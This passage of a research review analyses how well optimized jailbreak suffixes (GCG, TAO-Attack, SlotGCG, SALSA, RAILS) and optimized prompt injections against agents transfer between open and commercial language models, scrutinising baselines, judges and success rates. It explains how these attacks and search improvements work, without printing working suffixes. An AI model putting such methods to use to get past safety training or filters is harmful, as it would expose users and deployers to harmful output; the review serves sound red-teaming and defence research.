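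The defended models also began to sometimes answer harmful requests with fluent text that has no usable content, such as a description of an imaginary device. The team calls this hollow compliance and reasonably counts it as a failed attack, but an automatic judge can misclassify it as a success. The manual check confirmed only about nine of the roughly 58 responses from the defended Llama 3 that the automatic judge had flagged as successes.

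## Tests on open models unrelated to the sources

The suffixes in the 2023 experiments worked on several models they weren't optimized on, but few of the open targets had extensive safety training. Meade and colleagues therefore tried the same kind of suffix on 13 open models, including six preference-tuned ones. They gave less weight to commercial models because a company can block known suffixes or add filters without telling anyone.

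### Sixty-three suffixes

The first version of *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, released in April 2024 under a different title, reports three GCG runs on each of 21 source sets. Sixteen of the sets contained one model. The other five were two Vicuna models, the same two plus two Guanaco models, and one pair each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Joint optimization therefore produced only 15 of the 63 suffixes.

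Every search used the same 25 AdvBench requests and ran for at most 24 hours. The main transfer results use those requests too, so they test the suffixes on new models but not on new requests. Each request accounts for 4 percentage points in these results. The team cut the answers off at 64 tokens and used Llama Guard to judge them.

The team first tested three source sets from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicunas, and the two Vicunas plus the two Guanacos. The table shows six of the targets. A system message is text the model receives before the conversation starts.

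| Target model | Preference-tuned | System message | Harmful answers without a suffix | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Yes | Safety instructions | 0% | None |
| Starling-7B-β | Yes | Safety instructions | 0% | None |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | None | 0% | None |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | No | Safety instructions | 0% | Little or none |
| MPT-7B-Chat | No | General | 12% | Some, from two of the three source sets |
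| Guanaco-7B | No | General | 16% | Some, from both Vicuna-only sets |

Guanaco and Vicuna both descend from Meta's models, so MPT is the only clear case in this table of transfer to an unrelated model. Being related didn't guarantee transfer, though. The team used Vicuna 1.5, which is based on Llama 2, and its suffixes still failed on Llama2-7B-Chat.

### What the zeros rule out

The mean ΔASR was zero on Llama2-7B-Chat, Starling-7B-β and Gemma-7B. None of the three gave harmful answers without a suffix, so the zero means that Llama Guard also found none among the 225 answers each model gave with one (nine suffixes, each tried on 25 requests).

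Llama Guard probably missed some successes, but not enough to hide much transfer. If it catches 39% of them, as in the JailbreakBench comparison, and its errors are independent, then at any true ASR above about 3.4% it had more than a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the 225 answers.

That calculation covers only these nine suffixes, and another run could produce a better one. Even if half of all suffixes from the four-model set worked on Llama 2, all three tested would fail one time in eight.

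Meade and colleagues say that GCG does not "reliably" find suffixes that transfer "consistently", but they don't claim that transferable suffixes cannot exist. They call a search unreliable if most runs fail to find a good suffix, and transfer inconsistent if suffixes from one source set fail on most other models. An attack can fail both tests and still be dangerous. If one run in ten gave a suffix that worked on a particular target, ten independent runs would have a 65% chance of giving at least one such suffix.

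They don't dispute the 2023 measurements either. Using the original settings and phrase matching, they came close to the 2023 success rates for Vicuna-7B on both old and new requests. Their rates for Llama 2 differed more and varied widely among three suffixes. On the open models they rechecked, suffixes from the four-model set did about as well as in 2023, and sometimes better. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5.

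The study therefore refutes the claim that a GCG suffix from these source sets will generally work on any model trained to refuse, but not the weaker claim that some suffixes work on some other models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* calls transfer "empirically well-established", which is fair if it means only the weaker claim.

### Failed search and failed transfer

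A suffix can fail on a target because the search never found one that works on the source models, or because it found one that works only there. Leaving aside suffixes that work on the target but not on the sources,

share that work on the target = share that work on the sources × share of those that also work on the target

Only the last term measures transfer. When Vicuna is the source, a high share of the suffixes work on it, so the zeros on Llama 2, Starling and Gemma are real failures to transfer.

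The results from preference-tuned sources are harder to interpret. The team ran GCG on six such models separately and on three same-family pairs, which gave 27 suffixes. The three suffixes optimized on Llama2-13B-Chat had a mean ΔASR of only 4 points on that same model. Two of them produced no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 requests.

None of the nine source sets gave consistent transfer, and suffixes from the three pairs did not transfer to models outside their own pair. But two of the three suffixes from the Llama 2 pair failed on both Llama 2 models, so the evidence about transfer for that pair comes from a single suffix. Even if half of all working suffixes transferred, a single one would fail to transfer half the time.

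One of the paper's sample answers shows a different kind of failure, in which only the affirmative opening transferred. A suffix optimized on Starling-7B-α made Starling-7B-β begin its answer to a request about theft with "Sure", which the GCG loss rewards, but the model then explained how to avoid theft.

Because tokenizers limited the joint searches to related models, the study says little about varied source sets, which theory suggests should help most.

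### Preference-tuned and imitation-tuned targets

Meade and colleagues attribute the difference between target models to their safety training. To test this, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on different sets of example answers. They trained DistilLlama2-7B on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, Saferpaca-7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 2,000 about safety, and SelfAlign-7B on examples that a base model had generated using a few human-written guidelines.

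Without a suffix, these models seemed about as safe as the preference-tuned ones. Averaged over five benchmarks, DistilLlama2 gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests, Saferpaca to 2.1% and SelfAlign to 4.8%, compared with 1.0% for Starling-7B-β. But when the team ran GCG directly on them, all three reached a high ΔASR within the first few steps, while Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling took much longer.

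The team also looked for the source set that transferred best to each target. Even the best set had almost no success on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, while transfer to Koala and Saferpaca was high. Picking the best of about 20 sets overstates typical transfer, but it makes the near-zero results more convincing.

Refusing plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist suffixes. The clearest comparison is between DistilLlama2 and Llama2-7B-Chat, which share a base model and give similar answers to plain requests. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference data, because DistilLlama2 was trained for one pass on ordinary conversations, while Meta gave the chat model far more safety training.

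Whether a model was preference-tuned also doesn't predict very well how easy a target it is. OpenChat resisted most suffixes without any preference tuning. GPT-3.5 was one of the easiest commercial targets in 2023, even though it had been preference-tuned. Starling's developers made it by preference-tuning OpenChat, so some of Starling's resistance may have come from OpenChat.

The system messages are another possible explanation. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat received one that told them not to give harmful answers, while Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT received only general instructions. This may be why OpenChat behaved more like the preference-tuned models. The system messages can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma resisted without one and Saferpaca was vulnerable even though the team had trained it with the safety message.

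Starling and OpenChat did much worse in the AnchorRep study, where suffixes from outside their family worked on more than 40% of requests. But that study used different suffixes and requests, and it had no baseline. Running the same suffixes with and without the safety message would show how much of the gap the message explains.

### Better searches with one source model

Some of the targets that resisted in 2024 have since proved easier to break. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Yang team that studied image classifiers) argue that the GCG loss is too strict. It rewards one exact opening, although a model may comply in other words and different models tend to format their answers differently. Searching under these extra constraints may produce a string that works only on the source model.

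Their method puts an instruction in the prompt to begin with the desired opening, so the optimized string no longer has to impose an unusual wording. It also computes the loss on only the first few tokens of that opening, which leaves the model free to phrase and format the rest. The optimized string is a 100-token prefix to the request, not a suffix.

Each prefix was optimized on 20 HarmBench requests and tested on the benchmark's standard set of 200. The success rates are averages over three runs with Llama-3-8B as the only source model.

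| Model | GCG | Instruction, loss on the whole opening | Instruction, loss on the first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (source) | 31.5% | 51.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2% | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 4.5% | 10.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.8% | 87.5% |

The study reports no success rates for the added instruction without a prefix. On Vicuna and Qwen2, the instruction may account for most of the success, since changing the loss made no difference once the instruction was added. On Llama 2, success rose from 4.7% to 21.0% when only the loss changed, so the instruction alone is unlikely to explain the result.

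A better search accounts for part of the improvement, since success on the source model rose by a factor of 2.7. If success on Llama 2 had risen by the same factor, it would have reached about 6%, but it reached 21%. The new prefixes therefore seem to transfer better as well as work better on the source model. This estimate is rough because there were only three runs, and the results on Gemma varied especially widely, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

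With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source, success on Gemma rose similarly, from 1.0% to 15.8%. Gemma comes from Google and the source models from Meta, so these are the study's best examples of transfer to an unrelated open model with strong safety training. But the same Llama 2 prefixes reached only 5.2% on Llama 3. They worked on 77.8% of requests to Llama 2 itself, so the low rate on Llama 3 was a failure of transfer rather than of the search.

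The high success rates on the source models also weaken Meade and colleagues' conclusion that preference-tuned models are extremely hard to break directly. So does the 90.2% success rate on Llama 2 of RAILS, the gradient-free method of Nurlanov and colleagues, compared with 43.9% for GCG. The limits of GCG's search seem to explain much of the resistance it met in 2024.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* describes another optimizer, which gradually shifts probability among the possible tokens at every position instead of swapping one token at a time. Its suffixes from Vicuna 1.5 worked on 16.5% of 200 requests to Llama 2, while GCG suffixes worked on none. Suffixes optimized directly on Llama 2 did only slightly better, at 20.5%. Vicuna 1.5 is a relative of Llama 2, so this is not a test on an unrelated model.

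The same paper reports that suffixes optimized on Llama 2 worked on 20.5% of requests to Falcon, 26.5% to MPT and 47.0% to Mistral, which are less closely related targets. It reports no rates without a suffix, so some of the successes may not be due to the suffix, especially on a model like MPT that answers some harmful requests anyway. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on 49.0% of requests to Mistral, so Mistral's weakness probably explains its high rate more than the choice of source model does.

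### A hard target and a hundred tries

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was among the hardest targets in 2024. Rajput and colleagues report that SALSA, their generator trained on suffixes for other models, reached a 96% success rate on it. Ordinary GCG reached only 22% when they ran it directly on the target.

The 96% is the share of requests broken by at least one of 100 generated suffixes. With one suffix per request, the success rate was 5%. The last column below shows the expected success rate if each suffix had an independent 5% chance of working.

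| Suffixes per request | Reported success | Expected from independent 5% chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The two columns are close, so many weak suffixes together would account for most of the high rate. Meade and colleagues averaged the results of single suffixes, so a 5% success rate would have looked like a near-failure in their study. The two studies' findings on this model therefore differ much less than the success rates of 96% and near zero suggest.

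The generator may still be a practical threat, since it can produce 100 suffixes in a fraction of a second. But to measure how much the suffixes contribute, the experiment would need a baseline of 100 tries without a suffix. Nguyen and colleagues found that 100 such tries produced at least one answer marked as harmful for half of their requests to the smaller Llama 2 model.

SALSA is also no test of joint optimization, because it pools suffixes from separate searches, about three quarters of them on the same model.

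### Better searches with several source models

The recent studies rarely combine a stronger search with several source models and unrelated open targets. *SlotGCG* (2026), which also optimizes where in the prompt to insert the tokens, used only Vicuna-7B as a source for its universal attack. *TAO-Attack* (2026) also used only Vicuna-7B for its universal suffix, and tested transfer to closed models. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) includes a baseline that runs GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, but tests it on fine-tuned models that are probably related to the sources.

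Tan and colleagues tested suffixes optimized on the same pair of source models against targets from other families, mostly with very low success. But they used ordinary GCG, and both source models came from the Llama 2 family.

RAILS comes closest to filling the gaps in those tests, because it is strong on Llama 2 and can combine models with different tokenizers, but its published comparison of source sets used closed targets. Gemma-7B would now be a useful open target for such a comparison because it is unrelated to Llama, Vicuna and Qwen, and the best single-source attacks succeed on it 11% to 16% of the time. Those rates leave room to see a gain or loss from adding source models, which would have been hard to see when nearly every attack scored zero.

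## Tests on deployed commercial models

Transfer matters most for commercial chatbots, but they are the hardest targets to learn from because the company controls everything between the tester's prompt and the answer.

### What a test on a live service measures

A live service consists of a model and whatever the company has built around it. A filter may reject a prompt before it reaches the model or replace the answer afterwards, and the model may receive a system message that customers never see. *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, notes that Claude and Gemini came with filters that testers could not remove, so its results for them describe the whole service rather than the model alone. As far as its team knew, OpenAI's API had no such filters.

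Gibberish suffixes are easy to block with a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts to which a small language model assigns too low a probability. *SlotGCG* reports that such a filter cut the success of four GCG-type attacks to zero. Scattering the adversarial tokens through the request helped against several other defences but not this one. A company with such a filter could block most GCG suffixes without making its model any more resistant. A suffix's failure is therefore weak evidence that a commercial model is itself resistant, while a successful suffix must have got past both the model's training and any filters. Testers may also not know which defences are in place. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, attacked GLM-5.3-Flash through an interface with an undisclosed detector.

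Companies also change the models themselves. Given the 200 standard requests in *HarmBench* without any attack, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 16.5% and the November version with 35.0%. A success rate for "GPT-3.5" therefore means little without the model's version and its compliance rate when no attack is used. Old versions can also become unavailable. *HarmBench* left out OpenAI's models from March 2023 because the company had not guaranteed access to them beyond June 2024.

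Once a jailbreak is public, a company can train its model to refuse it or add it to a filter. In *HarmBench*, well-known hand-written jailbreaks worked on 25.9% of requests to the June version of GPT-3.5 but only 2.7% of requests to the November version, even though the November version was more willing to answer requests without a jailbreak. OpenAI may have trained the November version to recognise those jailbreaks, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

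Published suffixes are easy to collect. Stanford HELM (2024) ran the benchmark's GCG transfer prompts on GPT-4o and put the run's files, including one of the requests, on a public server. If an old suffix fails on a new model, a newly optimized one might still work.

The number of tries matters more on a live service than on an open model because, as Limbach and colleagues point out, attacks that need many queries risk detection. A success rate that allows 100 tries can therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice, while one that allows a single try understates it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Cost is a more practical measure than a success rate, but the ranking covers jailbreaks in general, not suffixes specifically.

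### The HarmBench transfer baseline

One of the attacks in *HarmBench* used GCG suffixes optimized on several open models at once. These are the attack's results against the commercial models on the standard requests.

| Target model | Plain request | With suffix | ΔASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 16.5% | 45.6% | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 35.0% | 55.8% | 20.8 |
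| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.0% | 21.0% | 14.0 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 9.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 15.6% | 4.1 |

A rate such as 1.2% would be 2.4 of the 200 requests, so these rates must be averages over several prompts per request, not counts of requests for which at least one prompt worked. A classifier labeled the answers, and an attempt at the harmful task counted as a success even if the result was wrong.

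The suffixes had a large effect only on GPT-3.5. The November version has the higher ASR and the June version the higher ΔASR, so which one looks weaker again depends on whether the baseline is subtracted. The ASR on Claude 1 is far below the 37.6% that Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 for their four-model suffix. The drop could be due to the different suffixes and requests used in the two studies, or to changes Anthropic may have made to its filters in between.

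With other kinds of request, the suffixes sometimes made the models less compliant. When a request referred to an accompanying passage of text, GPT-4 complied with 52.0% of plain requests and 47.5% of those with a suffix. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, Gemini Pro's compliance rate fell from 22.0% to 9.0%, perhaps because the gibberish made it harder for the model to recite a text exactly. Averaged over all three kinds of request, the suffixes made almost no difference on Gemini Pro or the June version of GPT-4.

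Suffixes were not the strongest transfer attack on most of these models. Readable prompts from TAP, refined against GPT-4 by an automated search, worked on 60% to 82% of standard requests to the four OpenAI models. The GPT-4 results don't strictly measure transfer, because the search had used GPT-4 itself. None of the TAP prompts worked on the Claude models, where the suffixes did slightly better.

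The benchmark did not test the commercial models with GCG suffixes optimized on a single source model. Its results are therefore a useful record of how one multi-source attack performed in early 2024, but they don't show whether the additional source models helped.

### Prompt injection from Qwen3-4B

A June 2026 test used much newer targets and a different task, prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to try to make the agent follow them. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested such attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which agents handle email, bank transfers, travel bookings and workplace chat. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. Software checked this by inspecting the environment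 afterwards, for example to see whether the agent had sent a particular email, so the results do not depend on a language-model judge.

The team ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each injection was the attacker's instruction in plain words, with 15 optimized tokens before it and 15 after. The single-task version optimized the tokens on one combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, while the universal version optimized them on 18 combinations together.

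For the transfer test, the team chose 20 combinations for which the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. This keeps out failed searches, which made some of Meade and colleagues' results hard to interpret. The team used four optimization runs and tested each resulting injection six times.

| Model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
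| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

The injections barely transferred to other companies' models, but they did transfer to much larger models in the same family, including the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training matter more than size.

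The figures for the larger Qwen3 models probably overstate how much the optimized tokens contributed. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker's instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the chat environment and 20% in banking, though almost never in the other two environments. The transfer results don't include this baseline for the larger models, which may have followed some of the instructions without the optimized tokens.

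The source figures are also inflated, because the team selected combinations on which the attack had succeeded against the source model. Over all 80 combinations, the two versions of the attack succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23.0% and 24.1% of the time. Part of the apparent drop from source to target therefore comes from the selection. The selection raised the single-task figure more than the universal one, which may partly explain why the universal injections seem to have lost less of their effectiveness.

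The 7.7% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only sign of transfer to another model family. The universal injections came from only four optimization runs, so a single good run could account for most of that rate.

GPT-5 was also hard to attack directly, with TAP succeeding in only 4.5% to 4.7% of tests. With the universal version of TAP, however, at least one of four attempts succeeded on 30% of the combinations. Repeated attempts could also raise the success rate of transferred injections above their averages of under 2%. GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting, which stops an attack that needs the agent to act on its own, so some injections may have influenced the model without counting as successes.

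The poor transfer may be partly due to GCG. TAP succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, nearly twice as often as GCG, and better search methods have improved transfer between open models. But other attacks also seem to transfer poorly between model families. Hofer and colleagues cite a public red-teaming competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on every closed model.

### Better results from Vicuna-7B

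Two other papers from 2026 report much better transfer. Both optimized on Vicuna-7B alone and aimed to make chatbots answer harmful requests. *TAO-Attack* changes the GCG loss, first to penalize refusals that follow the affirmative opening, and then to penalize answers that sound compliant but contain nothing harmful. *SlotGCG* places the tokens at several points inside the request, so its result is not strictly a suffix. Each paper also ran ordinary GCG for comparison.

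| Target model | GCG, run for *TAO-Attack* | *TAO-Attack* | GCG, run for *SlotGCG* | *SlotGCG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 82% | 3.1% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4% | 6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 4% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% | 3.6% |

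All the high success rates are on GPT-3.5. The *SlotGCG* figures in the table come from adding its token placement to ordinary GCG. The paper also added this placement to three other versions of GCG, and one of these reached 6.7% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper's highest rate on any commercial model other than GPT-3.5. The paper describes the transfer as strong for the version in the table and gives an average of 24.7%, but that average includes Vicuna-7B, the source model. Without Vicuna, the average is 14.6%, nearly all of it from GPT-3.5.

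Ordinary GCG succeeded on 30% of requests to GPT-3.5 in one paper and 3.1% in the other, although both used Vicuna-7B as the source model. The papers used different requests and judges, and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5. Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Because results for the same baseline differed tenfold, the new methods' success rates of 82% and 51% are weak evidence that one transfers better than the other.

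The 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 also includes requests used in the search, which made up 25 of the 50 test requests. The suffix worked on 41 requests, so even if it worked on all 25 old ones, it must have worked on at least 16 of the 25 new ones, or 64%. The transfer to GPT-3.5 is therefore real. The GPT-4 Turbo result doesn't establish transfer to new requests, because all four successes could have been on old ones. With 50 requests, the 95% Wilson interval for that result is 3% to 19%.

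Judging errors are a bigger concern for *SlotGCG* because only GPT-4 judged its transfer results, whereas people confirmed the successes in *TAO-Attack*. *SlotGCG* used both GPT-4 and human judges in its tests on open models, where GPT-4 counted GCG as successful on 98% of requests to Qwen2.5 and people counted it as successful on 68%. A human study by Limbach and colleagues found that automatic judges can overstate success by up to 213%, reporting more than three times the true rate. *SlotGCG* reports 7 successes out of 388 on GPT-4o and 14 out of 388 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a few mistakes by the judge would change these results considerably.

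Neither paper's transfer table shows how often the commercial models answer the same requests without an attack, and that rate varies widely between models and benchmarks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists safety scores on HarmBench requests of 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 is the best possible score. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, these scores come from plain requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore gave many unsafe answers on HarmBench with no suffix at all, yet it resisted nearly all the attacks in *SlotGCG*, which used the easier-to-recognise AdvBench requests. Its transfer rate could look high or low depending on which requests the experimenter chose.

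### Whether the 2026 results conflict

The three papers differ in almost every part of the test.

| | Hofer and colleagues | *TAO-Attack* | *SlotGCG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Qwen3-4B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B |
| What the attack must achieve | A specific action by an agent | A harmful answer | A harmful answer |
| Test cases | 20 combinations of tasks | 50 requests | 388 requests |
| Scoring | Average over repeated tests | One answer per request | One answer per request |
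| Judge | State of the environment | Phrases, GPT-4 Turbo and people | Phrases and GPT-4 |
| Highest rate on GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 82% | 50.8% |
| Highest rate on other commercial models | 7.7% | 8% | 6.7% |

The results agree better than the headline figures suggest. Excluding GPT-3.5, no attack in the table exceeds 8% on any commercial model. Hofer and colleagues tested none of the models used in the other two papers, so their results can't directly contradict those papers. Both Vicuna papers tested only one recent model in common, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found similarly low rates of 4% and 2.1%.

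The agreement is only rough because the tasks differ so much, and a low rate on one task doesn't imply a low rate on the other. A chatbot can comply with a harmful request in many ways, while an agent has to call the right tool with the right details. But an injected instruction to send an email may be harmless in itself, so the agent's training to refuse harmful requests may not apply.

The transfer within the Qwen3 family fits the idea that suffixes work best on models related to the one they were optimized on. The transfer from Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, to GPT-3.5 is weaker evidence for this idea, because suffixes optimized on other models have also worked well on GPT-3.5.

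RAILS, with three source models and up to 20 tries per request, reached a 51.2% success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro. *TAO-Attack*, with one source model and one try per request, reached 6% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The gap is weak evidence for using more source models, because the number of tries and the target model also differed.

All three 2026 papers in the table used one source model, so none of them tests whether more would help. Hofer and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that joint optimization might improve transfer between model families. Zou and colleagues, *HarmBench* and RAILS did use joint optimization, but they tested nothing newer than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newest targets in the three 2026 papers date from 2025. The low rates those papers report on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore do not show how a suffix optimized on several unrelated models would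 perform on those systems or on models released in 2026.

A developer could measure how much of the resistance comes from the model itself more reliably than an outsider could. It could keep the model version fixed and run the same new suffixes with its filters on and off.
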